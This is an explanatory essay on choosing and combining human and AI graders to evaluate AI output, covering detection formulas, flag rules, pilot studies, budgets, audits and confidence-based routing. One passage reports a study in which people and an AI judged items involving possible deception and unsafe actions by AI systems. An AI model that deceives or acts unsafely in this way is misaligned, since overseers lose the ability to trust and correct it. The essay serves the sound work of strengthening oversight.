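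An evaluator can also check whether graders are consistent with themselves. *Context Matters in Expert Performance* summarizes a proposal by David Weiss and Shanteau, who define expertise as treating like cases alike and unlike cases differently. To test this, an evaluator could mix the same AI answers into a grader's work twice, a few weeks apart. If the grader's two scores for the same answer typically differ by 3 points, while scores for different answers range over 40 points, the grader is responding to something in the answers. If the two scores typically differ by 20 points, much of that range is noise. Consistency alone isn't enough, because a grader who gives every answer 70 is consistent but doesn't distinguish between answers.

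Inconsistency makes judgments less accurate. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments and applied it to new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because they applied the same rules every time. Checking whether graders agree with themselves can reveal the unreliable ones, but it can't prove that the reliable ones are right, because a grader who has learned the wrong dose will approve it every time.

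### People who use AI to write

Useful experience may not show up as a formal qualification. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked freelancers to distinguish American newspaper and magazine articles from AI-written ones with the same headlines. Of the first five freelancers, four rarely or never used AI for writing and did little better than chance. The fifth edited AI-generated text every day and was almost perfect. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar experience, and all four did well on the same articles.

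| On the first 60 articles | AI articles detected | Human articles wrongly called AI | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people who didn't use AI for writing | 57% | 52% | 4.0 |
| Five frequent users | 93% | 4% | 4.4 |

The two groups were almost equally confident, so an evaluator couldn't have told them apart by asking how sure they were. The people without the relevant experience looked for unusual words, correct grammar or a neutral tone. The frequent users knew which words and sentence patterns AI models overuse.

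The five frequent users then judged 240 more articles, including some that an AI had paraphrased or rewritten to sound human. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong only once. They received no training or feedback during the study, but their ordinary work probably met both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. AI-generated text has regular patterns, and someone who edits a chatbot's drafts knows that AI wrote them and can learn to recognize those patterns.

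Russell's result fits the idea that Clark's crowd workers needed far more practice than they got, although Clark used shorter texts and an older model. But the result comes from only five frequent users, and recognizing who wrote an article doesn't require checking whether it is true. It supports choosing graders who have experience with the exact task, but not using frequent chatbot users to grade proofs or medical advice.

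One of the five also shows that a good record can quickly stop predicting accuracy. This person detected 87% to 100% of the AI articles in the first three batches, which came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those from OpenAI's newer o1-Pro and none of the o1-Pro articles rewritten to sound human. The annotator had relied too heavily on an informal style as a sign of human writing. The majority vote of all five still missed only one of those 60 o1-Pro articles, but an evaluator who had chosen this person alone because of the earlier scores would have missed 55.

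## Whether the panel votes on a verdict or searches for errors

In the earlier example of proofs with a false step, a majority vote by one specialist and eight mathematicians from other fields rejects only about four in 1,000. If one objection is enough to send a proof for closer checking, the same nine people flag about 914 in 1,000.

### One objection or a majority

Under an any-flag rule, one grader's objection is enough to mark an item for checking. Suppose each grader has the same chance p of catching a fault, and the graders' misses are unrelated. Each grader misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. This gives the detection formula:

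chance that at least one grader catches the fault = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Nine graders who each catch a fault 20% of the time will together catch it 87% of the time under the any-flag rule, where one flag is enough, but only about 2% of the time by majority vote. A specialist who catches it 80% of the time does slightly worse than the nine under the any-flag rule and far better than they do under a majority vote. An evaluator therefore has to choose the rule before choosing between a few experts and many graders.

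Under the any-flag rule, the graders' false alarms also add up. If each of the nine graders wrongly flags 5% of sound answers, 37% of sound answers will get at least one flag. The table shows the results of requiring different numbers of flags for 1,000 AI answers, 100 of them faulty.

| Flags needed out of nine | Faulty answers caught | Sound answers flagged | Answers to check |
|---|---|---|---|
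| 1 | 87% | 37% | about 420 |
| 2 | 56% | 7% | about 120 |
| 3 | 26% | 1% | about 34 |
| 5 (majority) | 2% | almost none | about 2 |

When one flag is required, about four in five flagged answers are sound, so someone has to check the flagged answers before the evaluator rejects any. Requiring two flags removes most of that work but raises the share of faulty answers missed from 13% to 44%.

The rule works only for objections that someone can check. Suppose nine graders judge whether legal memos are persuasive, and each dislikes a fifth of them as a matter of taste. By the same formula, at least one grader will object to 87% of the memos, and no check can show who is right.

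Adding graders doesn't help if none of them can see the fault, because when p is zero the formula gives zero for any number of graders. An average detection rate can hide this problem. If each grader has a 40% chance of catching any given fault in one half of the faults and can't see the other half, the average is 20%, the same as before. But nine of these graders would find only 49% of the faults instead of 87%.

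### How many novices replace a specialist?

Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, measured how much expertise helps people find problems. He gave three groups a printed exchange between a customer and a telephone banking system and asked them to find features that would confuse or delay users. The groups were 31 novices (computer science students with no training in interface design), 19 usability specialists, and 14 people who specialized in both usability and telephone systems. Nielsen counted 16 problems and treated a group as having found one if at least one member had.

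| Evaluators | Share found by one person | People needed to find most problems |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 22% | 14 (just over 75% found) |
| Usability specialists | 41% | 3 to 5 (74% to 87%) |
| Specialists in usability and telephone systems | 60% | 2 to 3 (81% to 90%) |

Many novices could therefore replace a few specialists, but it took more of them than the detection formula predicts. With an average detection rate of 22%, five novices should find 71% of the problems and six should find more than 75%, but five found only 51%.

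The formula overestimates because the novices' chances of finding a problem varied so much from one problem to the next. Over two thirds of them noticed that the system told the customer too late that the transfer wasn't allowed. None noticed that it used both "enter" and "press" for the same action, though 57% of the people with both specialties did. Applying the formula to each problem separately and averaging the results gives about 50% for five novices, very close to what Nielsen found.

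Experience with telephone systems helped mainly in finding problems specific to those systems. Only 11% of the usability specialists noticed that the menu should describe each option before giving its number, so that callers don't have to remember the number while they listen. Among specialists who also knew telephone systems, 71% noticed. For an AI-written treatment plan, the equivalent might be a doctor who has treated the disease, working alongside doctors who know how to check plans in general.

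Nielsen himself missed six of the 16 problems at first and added them after reading other people's lists. The count omits any problem that he and all 64 evaluators missed, so the true detection rates may be lower. He also didn't compare the groups' false alarms, which could have made 14 novices much more trouble to use than two specialists.

### Estimating how many faults remain

After a search, an evaluator will want to know how many faults the graders missed. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, estimated this from how much different searchers' findings overlap. If there are N problems and each searcher has the same chance λ of finding any one of them, i searchers should find

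Found(i) = N × (1 − (1 − λ)^i)

The evaluator can work out both unknowns from the average number found by one searcher and the average number found by two together:

λ = 2 − Found(2)/Found(1)

N = Found(1)/λ

Suppose graders find an average of 10 faults each in an AI-written report, and pairs of graders find an average of 16 different faults between them. Then each grader finds 40% of the faults on average (λ = 0.4), and the report has 25 faults (N = 25). Five graders should find about 23 of them and miss about two.

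The model fitted the results of 11 usability studies well, with an average λ of 0.31, but its estimates of the total number of problems were rough when there were few searchers. With four searchers, the standard deviation of the estimate was 21% of the number of problems observed, and with ten it was 5%.

The model underestimates how many faults remain when some are much harder to see than others. If the AI-written report also contains 15 faults that none of the graders can recognize, their findings will be the same. The evaluator will still calculate that two faults remain, when there are 17.

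One of the 11 studies shows a milder version of this. Fifteen people tried out a set of office programs and ran into 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one person. The fitted model estimated a total of 166 problems, 21 more than were found. But if all 166 had been equally easy to find, only about 50 would have turned up exactly once. Since 76 did, many problems were probably hard to find, and the true total was probably higher than 166. If graders mostly report different faults, an evaluator should expect that more remain to be found.

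### Reviewers of code and research papers

Security flaws are a good test of searching for errors because a reviewer can demonstrate them. In one experiment, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known security flaws, and none found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also reported more false ones, so an evaluator who picks graders for finding many faults may also pick those who raise the most false alarms.

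The value of p also depends on what reviewers are looking for. In *Less is More* (2022), about 150 developers reviewed code with hidden security flaws, and those told to focus on security were "eight times more likely" to detect one. That figure must refer to odds, because 21% of the developers without the instruction noticed a flaw in how the code protected passwords, and eight times 21% is more than 100%. The most common reason developers gave for missing the flaw was a lack of knowledge or experience, followed by a focus on other aspects of the code.

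This may explain why adding reviewers has had mixed results in real software projects. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) found that files with more reviewers in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, were more likely to contain security flaws, though riskier files may attract more reviewers. Files whose reviewers had experience fixing such flaws were less likely to contain them. *A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) found initial evidence in the same project that more than two reviewers find more security issues. According to *SeRe* (2026), an analysis of 3,126 open-source projects linked thorough review to fewer flaws but found that the number of reviewers mattered little.

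Only about 1% of Chromium's review comments concerned security, so many reviewers were probably not looking for security flaws. If each reviewer has a 1% chance of noticing a flaw, ten reviewers together have less than a 10% chance. One reviewer who knows what to look for and has a 50% chance is far more likely to find it than all ten.

Peer reviewers miss most errors in research papers, even though finding them is part of the job. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three test papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some received training between papers, either in person or from a self-teaching package, but it helped only slightly.

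If every major error in the first paper had been equally easy to find, three independent reviewers would together have found about 64% of them. The real figure would be lower, because some errors were much easier to find than others. On each paper, over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed that the trial had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. An editor who read the objections would learn more than one who only counted recommendations, since a single reviewer could have pointed out the bias.

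In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (2015), Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues asked 260 readers, half of them medical students, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures of a published heart trial. The trial report had 39 known discrepancies, such as percentages that no whole number of patients could produce. On average, 95% of readers missed each discrepancy, and 62% of readers found none. Readers who spent more time tended to find slightly more (correlation 0.22). Only 30% later described searching both of the main tables, so many of the misses were probably due to a lack of effort rather than knowledge.

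Together, the 260 readers found two discrepancies that Cole and colleagues had missed in their own long analysis. But none noticed that the figures implied a patient with a negative score on a heart failure scale that has none. By the detection formula, 260 readers with an average 4.7% chance of spotting a given discrepancy should miss almost nothing.

### Many search, a few confirm

An evaluator can get the high detection rate of the any-flag rule without rejecting every flagged answer. Many graders first search for faults separately, noting where each fault is and why it is a fault. A few specialists then check only those objections. They need to understand faults that graders have already described, which is often easier than finding them.

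*Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* used a version of this design. Three scientists searched each report separately for factual or mathematical discrepancies that anyone could recognize without specialist knowledge. They pooled their lists and removed duplicates. A senior scientist then joined them to examine each candidate, and they accepted it only if all four agreed. Letting one person block a discrepancy is reasonable for arithmetic, where people can settle a disagreement by redoing the sum, but it could lead the panel to reject a correct objection that only one of the four understood.

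Suppose nine searchers read the 1,000 answers above, and a single flag is enough to send an answer to the specialist. The specialist receives about 420 answers, of which 87 are faulty. If the specialist confirms 95% of the real faults and mistakenly upholds 2% of the false alarms, the two stages together catch about 82 of the 100 faulty answers and reject about seven sound ones. A specialist working alone with an 80% detection rate would catch about as many, but would have to read all 1,000 answers in full. The two-stage design saves money only if the searchers are cheap, because nine people reading 1,000 answers each would take far more time in total.

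Confirming an objection can still require specialist knowledge. In an industrial experiment, developers judged which warnings from a code-analysis program identified real security flaws. Only developers with specific kinds of experience did better than chance, and experience with such programs more than doubled the number of correct answers. *SeRe* cites research in which combining several programs found more flaws but made this work harder, because 76% of the warnings were irrelevant. A checker who sees mostly false alarms may also start to dismiss warnings about real flaws.

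A specialist who checks only what the searchers flag never sees the faults they miss. In the example, about 13 of the 580 unflagged answers are faulty, so if the specialist reads 100 of them in full, about two should be faulty. Finding ten would suggest that the searchers had missed a whole class of faults, and that the evaluator needs different searchers or new instructions.

### AI models as searchers

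AI models make the first stage much cheaper. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in 2,500 published AI papers. A second GPT-5 pass then tried to remove false alarms. In 60 papers where GPT-5 reported at least one potentially serious mistake, the researchers checked all 316 reported mistakes and confirmed 263 (83%). One confirmed mistake was a data set size given as 30 million pairs instead of 0.3 million.

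The researchers were checking the output of their own system and could read its reasoning, which may have made them too ready to agree, as Recchia's freelancers were with GPT-4. To measure how many mistakes the program missed, Bianchi and colleagues inserted 90 into copies of five of their own papers, and the program found 60%. The second pass kept false alarms low but may also have removed some real mistakes.

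Several different models together catch more errors than one model alone. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. Refine.ink, a commercial reviewing tool, caught only 57 but found the most errors that every other system missed. An evaluator choosing searchers should therefore consider how many errors each finds that the others miss, as well as how many it finds alone.

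Those 93 catches came from 3,641 comments by the 11 systems in the main comparison, or about 364 comments per paper, including duplicates. Litvak did not check how many were false alarms, and some comments must have identified real flaws in the original papers. GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents a paper, so paying an expert to sort through the comments would cost far more than the search.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, found similar detection rates in papers from eight fields. They used OpenAIReview, an open-source program that has a model check a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary. With GPT-5.5, it caught 71.6% of the planted errors, compared with 59.8% when the same model reviewed the whole paper from a single prompt. Six models together caught 83.3%. They would have caught about 99% if their misses had been unrelated, so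 they often missed the same errors.

When Nguyen and colleagues offered the program to the public, users liked its comments 1.44 times as often as they disliked them. Most complaints were about false alarms and trivial objections, which an any-flag rule produces when nobody filters the flags.

The errors in both tests were planted in existing papers, and AI-written work may contain different ones. But the seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, which searchers could also miss in AI output. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, readers can't tell whether the researchers left out results they didn't like. Searchers who look for mistakes in the text can easily overlook what is missing from it, so an evaluator could give them a list of what a complete answer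 must contain and have them search for each item.

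## Which panel suits which kind of AI output

One piece of AI output can need several panels. A reply to a patient, for example, has to be clear, accurate and suited to that patient's condition. Ordinary readers can judge its clarity, and careful graders with a search engine can check many of the facts, but judging whether the advice suits the patient may require someone who treats the disease. An evaluator should score these qualities separately, because a clear explanation can offset a wrong dose in a single overall score.

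| Output | Likely errors | Risk of shared error | Panel's job | Panel that fits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday helpfulness and clarity | Haste, personal taste | Moderate: length and fluent style can sway everyone | Estimate what users prefer | Many ordinary users who compare answers side by side | Strong for simple language tasks, moderate for long answers |
| Factual claims that can be looked up | Mostly too little effort | Moderate, higher if graders use the same source | Choose a verdict | Five to 15 people who search separately | Fairly strong for news, weaker for technical claims |
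| Medical and legal documents | Haste and missing knowledge | High for rare exceptions | Search for faults, then judge how serious they are | Several professionals who search, and a specialist in the exact matter who checks what they find | Strong for pooled diagnoses, limited for documents |
| Creative work | Differences in taste more than errors | High if graders have similar training | Estimate preferences | A sample of the intended readers, with editors' scores kept separate | Limited |
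| Research-level mathematics and science | Missing knowledge | High among non-specialists | Search for faults | Two or three specialists in the exact topic, plus a formal check where possible | Good on what specialists find, few direct comparisons |
| Software | Untested cases, security flaws | High for faults nobody is looking for | Search for faults | Automated tests and AI reviewers, then developers who know the relevant kind of flaw | Moderate |
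| Forecasts | Random error, surprises | High for surprises | Estimate probabilities | Five or more people with good records, averaged | Strong for the next few months, weak for decades |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a simpler rule, with crowds judging simple preferences and fluency and experts judging technical accuracy and safety. That is reasonable for clear cases, but many technical claims are harder to assign because anyone can look them up in principle, yet checking one can take hours. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level specialists check AI-written research reports on questions from their own fields. The researchers hid claims with known answers among the others, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

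AI checkers then challenged the specialists' verdicts with evidence, and the specialists decided who was right. After four rounds, the specialists judged 90.9% of the hidden claims correctly. The AI checkers also improved from round to round, so reviewing disputes doesn't explain the whole gain. Even so, specialists may be more useful for settling disputes about a long report than for checking every sentence in it.

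### What formal verification leaves to people

For some mathematics, software can check correctness in place of human graders. In the programming language Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a program checks that every step follows. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any panel could read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Several independent programs had checked the proof, and two tools had confirmed that it proved the hypothesis exactly as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

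No program can confirm that the statement in the library means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory vetted that statement, but newer ones have had less scrutiny. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements whose contributors have fixed 291 that didn't match the intended mathematics. Some were mistakes in translating the mathematics into Lean. Others arose because the original text left out a condition or was wrong, and these are harder to fix for someone who knows Lean but not the field. The project therefore requires reviewers who know both.

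Sometimes the original problem is unclear. An AI system proved Erdős Problem 728 in Lean in January 2026, but the problem's wording was vague and nobody was sure what the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026).

AI models cannot yet safely replace this review. In *AI4SLT* (2026), an account of formalizing statistical theory, three wrong statements survived repeated checks by the AI until a person constructed counterexamples. *AI4SLT* recommends having people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it. Two or three reviewers who know both Lean and the field can do this under an any-flag rule, because one example that the statement handles wrongly is enough to show a mismatch.

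A formal check can find gaps in a proof that AI reviewers miss. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) went through several independent AI reviews, and all of them missed gaps that appeared when GPT-5.6-Sol rewrote the arguments in Lean. But the check covers only the Lean version. For *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), an AI tool produced a valid formal proof while ChatGPT's written draft still contained a gap. The tool had used a different construction at that step, and the authors noticed only later. If readers will rely on the written proof, someone has to compare it with the formal one. Specialists must also judge whether the theorem is new and worth proving.

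Software raises the same problem. A program can pass every test and still do the wrong thing if the tests don't capture what the user wanted.

### Running a pilot study

Where no machine can give the verdict, a pilot study shows how the available graders perform on the actual output:

1. Draw about 200 items at random from the AI system's real output, and mix in some with known answers, such as sound answers with one planted fault.
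2. Establish reference answers. Where no test result or later outcome exists, have specialists who are not taking part in the comparison settle each item and write down their evidence.
3. Have three specialists and nine moderately qualified graders judge every item separately, with the same instructions. Let them say that they can't tell, or that two answers are equally good. As *BayesJudge* proves, forced choices can't distinguish an evenly divided panel from one with no preference.
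4. Calculate each grader's accuracy, separately for sound and faulty items.
5. Calculate the error correlation for each pair of graders.
6. Draw many random panels of each size from the graders, combine their verdicts by the intended rule, and record the average accuracy.
7. Examine what the panels missed, and use the tests of effort and knowledge to see whether more time or better instructions would help.
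8. Check the chosen panel on items that played no part in choosing it.

For step 5, let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of items that the two graders get wrong, and p₁₂ the share that both get wrong:

ρ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two graders are each wrong on 40 of 200 items, and both are wrong on 20 of them, the correlation between their errors is (0.10 − 0.04)/0.16, or about 0.38. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about eight items.

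Suppose step 6 gives these results:

| Panel size | Moderately qualified graders | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 95% |
| 3 | 81% | 97% |
| 5 | 84% | not tested |
| 9 | 85% | not tested |

Expanding the panel from five moderately qualified graders to nine raises accuracy by only one percentage point, so the evaluator can stop at five. The curve also suggests that no number of these graders would match one specialist. If the panel's accuracy were still rising steeply at nine graders, the evaluator could try a larger one. If the specialists also did badly, the instructions or the reference answers might be the problem.

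Real panels can show a similar pattern. When Jain and colleagues had people check AI-written sentences, individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of five or six people was right 80.6% of the time.

An evaluator who needs only an average score may want even fewer graders per item, because the same money can then pay for grading more items. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used crowd workers to help test explanations of what parts of a neural network respond to, and found that one or two raters per item gave the lowest error at most budgets.

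### Mixed panels and audits

In a mixed panel, moderately qualified graders judge every item and specialists judge only some. The simplest rule is to send specialists every item on which the other graders disagree. (When the panel is searching for faults, a single objection counts as disagreement, and the specialists confirm or reject it.)

Under this rule, specialists review the items where the cheaper graders' verdict is weakest, but they never see a mistake that every grader made. Kohli found that when nine AI judges agreed unanimously, their verdict was wrong 9.1% of the time. Specialists therefore also need to audit a random sample of the unanimous items.

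The audit has to be random so that its results apply to the items nobody audited. If specialists audit 5% of the unanimous items and find four wrong verdicts, the evaluator can estimate a total of about 80 among all the unanimous items. That estimate would not hold if someone had picked the audited items because they looked suspicious. It is also better not to tell the specialists what the other graders decided, since people tend to go along with an answer they have already seen.

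An audit can also reveal what kind of mistake the graders share. If all five approved the usual dose for a patient with failing kidneys, the evaluator can search for other answers that involve kidney disease and send those to a specialist too.

### A budget for 1,000 items

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 AI answers to mark sound or faulty. A moderately qualified grader charges $4 per verdict and a specialist charges $60, so five graders per answer cost $20,000 and one specialist per answer costs $60,000. In a mixed plan, five graders judge every answer, and a specialist judges the 200 answers the graders disagree on plus 40 of the 800 they agree on. This plan costs $20,000 + 240 × $60 = $34,400.

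Suppose also that the specialist is right 95% of the time on any answer, and that the five graders' majority is right on 55% of the disputed answers. The result then depends on how often the five are unanimously wrong.

| Plan | Cost | Wrong verdicts if 9% of unanimous verdicts are wrong | Wrong verdicts if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five graders | $20,000 | 162 | 106 |
| Mixed | $34,400 | about 80 | about 27 |
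| Specialist on every answer | $60,000 | 50 | 50 |

At the 9% rate, the mixed plan avoids about half of the five graders' mistakes, at roughly $175 per mistake avoided. Having a specialist judge every answer avoids about 30 more, at about $850 each. That could be worth paying if a wrong verdict might harm a patient, but probably not if the evaluator is comparing two chatbots' travel advice.

If 2% of the five graders' unanimous verdicts are wrong, the mixed plan is more accurate than having a specialist grade every answer, because the specialist is wrong about 5% of the time. The two plans are equally accurate when about 5% of unanimous verdicts are wrong.

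Almost all of the improvement comes from the disputed answers. The audit costs $2,400 and corrects very few mistakes, but without it the evaluator can't tell which column of the table applies. Forty answers are barely enough. If four of the 40 verdicts are wrong, the true error rate could be from 3% to 24%, and if none is wrong, it could still be as high as 9%. The specialist will also wrongly reject about two correct verdicts, so a second specialist should review any verdict the first one rejects. Auditing 200 answers instead of 40 would cost $12,000 and give a much firmer estimate.

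Cheap graders can cost more than their listed price. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of what "they" refers to in sentences, the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of 41 crowd workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. At the same discard rate, five usable verdicts per answer would cost about $45,500 here, and the mixed plan would cost about as much as having a specialist grade every answer.

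The pilot would cost $43,200 with 200 items, nine graders and three specialists, which is more than the whole mixed plan. An evaluator with only 1,000 answers could use 50 items for $10,800 and accept rougher figures, while one who will use the same panel for years can justify using all 200.

### When only the average score matters

The mixed plan is designed to get individual verdicts right. An evaluator who only wants to know what share of an AI system's answers are sound can do better by paying specialists to judge a random sample. For $34,400, specialists can judge 573 answers. If about half the answers are sound, the resulting score will typically be about 2 percentage points off the score specialists would give on all the system's answers. At the 9% rate, the mixed plan's score would typically be off by 4 or 5 points, because each correction in the small audit stands for 20 answers.

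A cheap AI judge can make the specialists' time go further. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how to combine a cheap rater with an expensive one. The cheap rater scores every item, the expensive rater scores a random share, and the differences between them correct the average. If the aim is the most precise average for the money, the best share to send to the expensive rater is

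share = √( (c/C) × D/(V − D) )

Here c and C are the prices per item of the cheap and expensive raters, D is the average squared difference between their scores, and V is the variance of the expensive rater's scores. When D is too close to V, the cheap scores don't help and the expensive rater should score everything.

Suppose the specialist calls half of all answers sound, and an AI judge that costs 10 cents per answer disagrees with the specialist on 15% of all answers. Then V = 0.25 and D = 0.15, so the specialist should judge 5% of the answers. This costs about 36% less than using the specialist alone for the same precision. By the same calculation, five graders who together cost $20 per answer would save money only if their majority disagreed with the specialist on fewer than about 6% of answers.

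The evaluator can save more by sending the specialist a larger share of the items that the cheap rater is likely to get wrong. Under the optimal rule, an item's chance of being sent is proportional to the square root of the cheap rater's expected squared error, up to 100%. Question types that the AI judge gets wrong 36% of the time would go to the specialist twice as often as types it gets wrong 9% of the time. Every item has some chance of being sent, so the correction still accounts for the AI judge's confident mistakes.

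In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues used a small AI model as the cheap rater and a large one, voting repeatedly on each pair of answers, as the expensive rater. They estimated how often the large model would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's. Their rule needed about 40% of the usual budget to get within about 5 percentage points of the large model's overall figure. When people gave the expensive verdicts, choosing items by the cheap rater's uncertainty was little better than choosing them at random.

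### Routing by confidence

An evaluator can also use an AI judge's confidence in its verdicts to decide what people should check. Jain and colleagues had people, working without AI help, judge the sentences on which their AI fact-checker was least confident. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, because people were right about 11 percentage points more often than the AI on those sentences.

A larger test on harder material, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. It collected judgments on 3,957 items, including possible deception and unsafe actions by AI systems. Panels of three people were right on 62.5% of the items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. Knowing which of the two to trust on each item would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of data sets, confidence measures and pairings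 of people with AI. On average, even the best rule for assigning items to people or AI in each combination was 0.3 percentage points less accurate than using only the people or only the AI, whichever did better.

That comparison is a little harsh, because an evaluator would need a pilot to learn which source does better, and the study deliberately used tasks that AI models found difficult. But the confidence scores were only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones, and if confident verdicts are accepted automatically, people never see the ones that are mistaken. A random audit of confident verdicts is therefore as necessary as an audit of unanimous grades.

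The study does support combining people with AI instead of adding a second AI. People's errors correlated with AI models' errors at 0.41, while Claude Sonnet's errors correlated with those of Google's Gemini at 0.60. Much of this advantage disappeared when people saw Claude's suggestions first. Without help, they were right on 36.7% of the items that Claude got wrong, but when they chose from its three best answers, they were right on only 20.6%. An evaluator who wants people to catch an AI judge's mistakes should collect their verdicts before showing them its answers.

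*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets the confidence threshold more carefully. A cheap AI judge first compares two answers. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to a stronger judge, and if the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the pair gets no verdict. To measure confidence, the method has the judge simulate several human annotators from examples of their choices, and treats agreement among the simulations as a sign that people would agree too.

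The evaluator first chooses a target, such as 85% agreement with people, and has people judge a few hundred pairs. The method starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step, stopping before disagreement with people, plus a margin for sampling error, exceeds the limit. On comparisons of chatbots' answers, it met the 85% target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. In the method, GPT-4 was the most expensive judge and gave only 17.5% of the verdicts.

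The method left 37% of the pairs undecided, so an evaluator with 1,000 pairs would still need people to judge about 370. People also disagreed with one another more on the undecided pairs. The models are old, but the procedure would work with newer ones. But the procedure guarantees agreement with people, not accuracy, so if people tend to prefer a fluent wrong answer, the AI judge has to pick it too.

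### Choosing which items people should grade

Sending every disputed item to specialists can waste money, because specialists may also disagree about some of them. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the part of an AI judge's uncertainty that more labels can reduce from the part that reflects real disagreement among people. Lail had an AI judge predict how 100 people had divided over each of 3,113 language questions, then compared rules for choosing a tenth of the questions for further human labels. Choosing by the reducible part removed 83% more of the judge's error than choosing by total uncertainty. Choosing the questions with the fewest labels so far did almost as well, so an evaluator can start with that rule. The labels came from ordinary annotators, so the result still needs testing with specialists.

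Before trusting an AI judge, an evaluator also has to check how closely its scores follow people's. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of items people have to grade for this check. Several other AI models first score every item, which shows how well the judge agrees with them overall. The method then draws 20 random samples, each as large as the grading budget allows, and people grade only the one in which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to the overall figure.

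Across 15 sets of human ratings, the method's estimates of the judge's agreement with people had 18.7% less error than estimates from ordinary random samples. On average, it needed 32.5% fewer human ratings for the same precision. In a medical example, 25 ratings replaced 50. If each rating takes a specialist five minutes at $500 an hour, that saves $1,041.67.

The advantage is an average over many trials. In a single trial, Metric Match came closer than a random sample only 53.8% of the time, and with 50 items it did about as well as chance. It also relies on the AI models' agreement with each other as a guide to their agreement with people. If all the models miss the same wrong dose, they appear to agree perfectly on that answer, and the method doesn't ensure that people see enough such answers. Unell and colleagues warn against treating a judge's reliability as accuracy, so evaluators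 who use this method still need some items with known answers.
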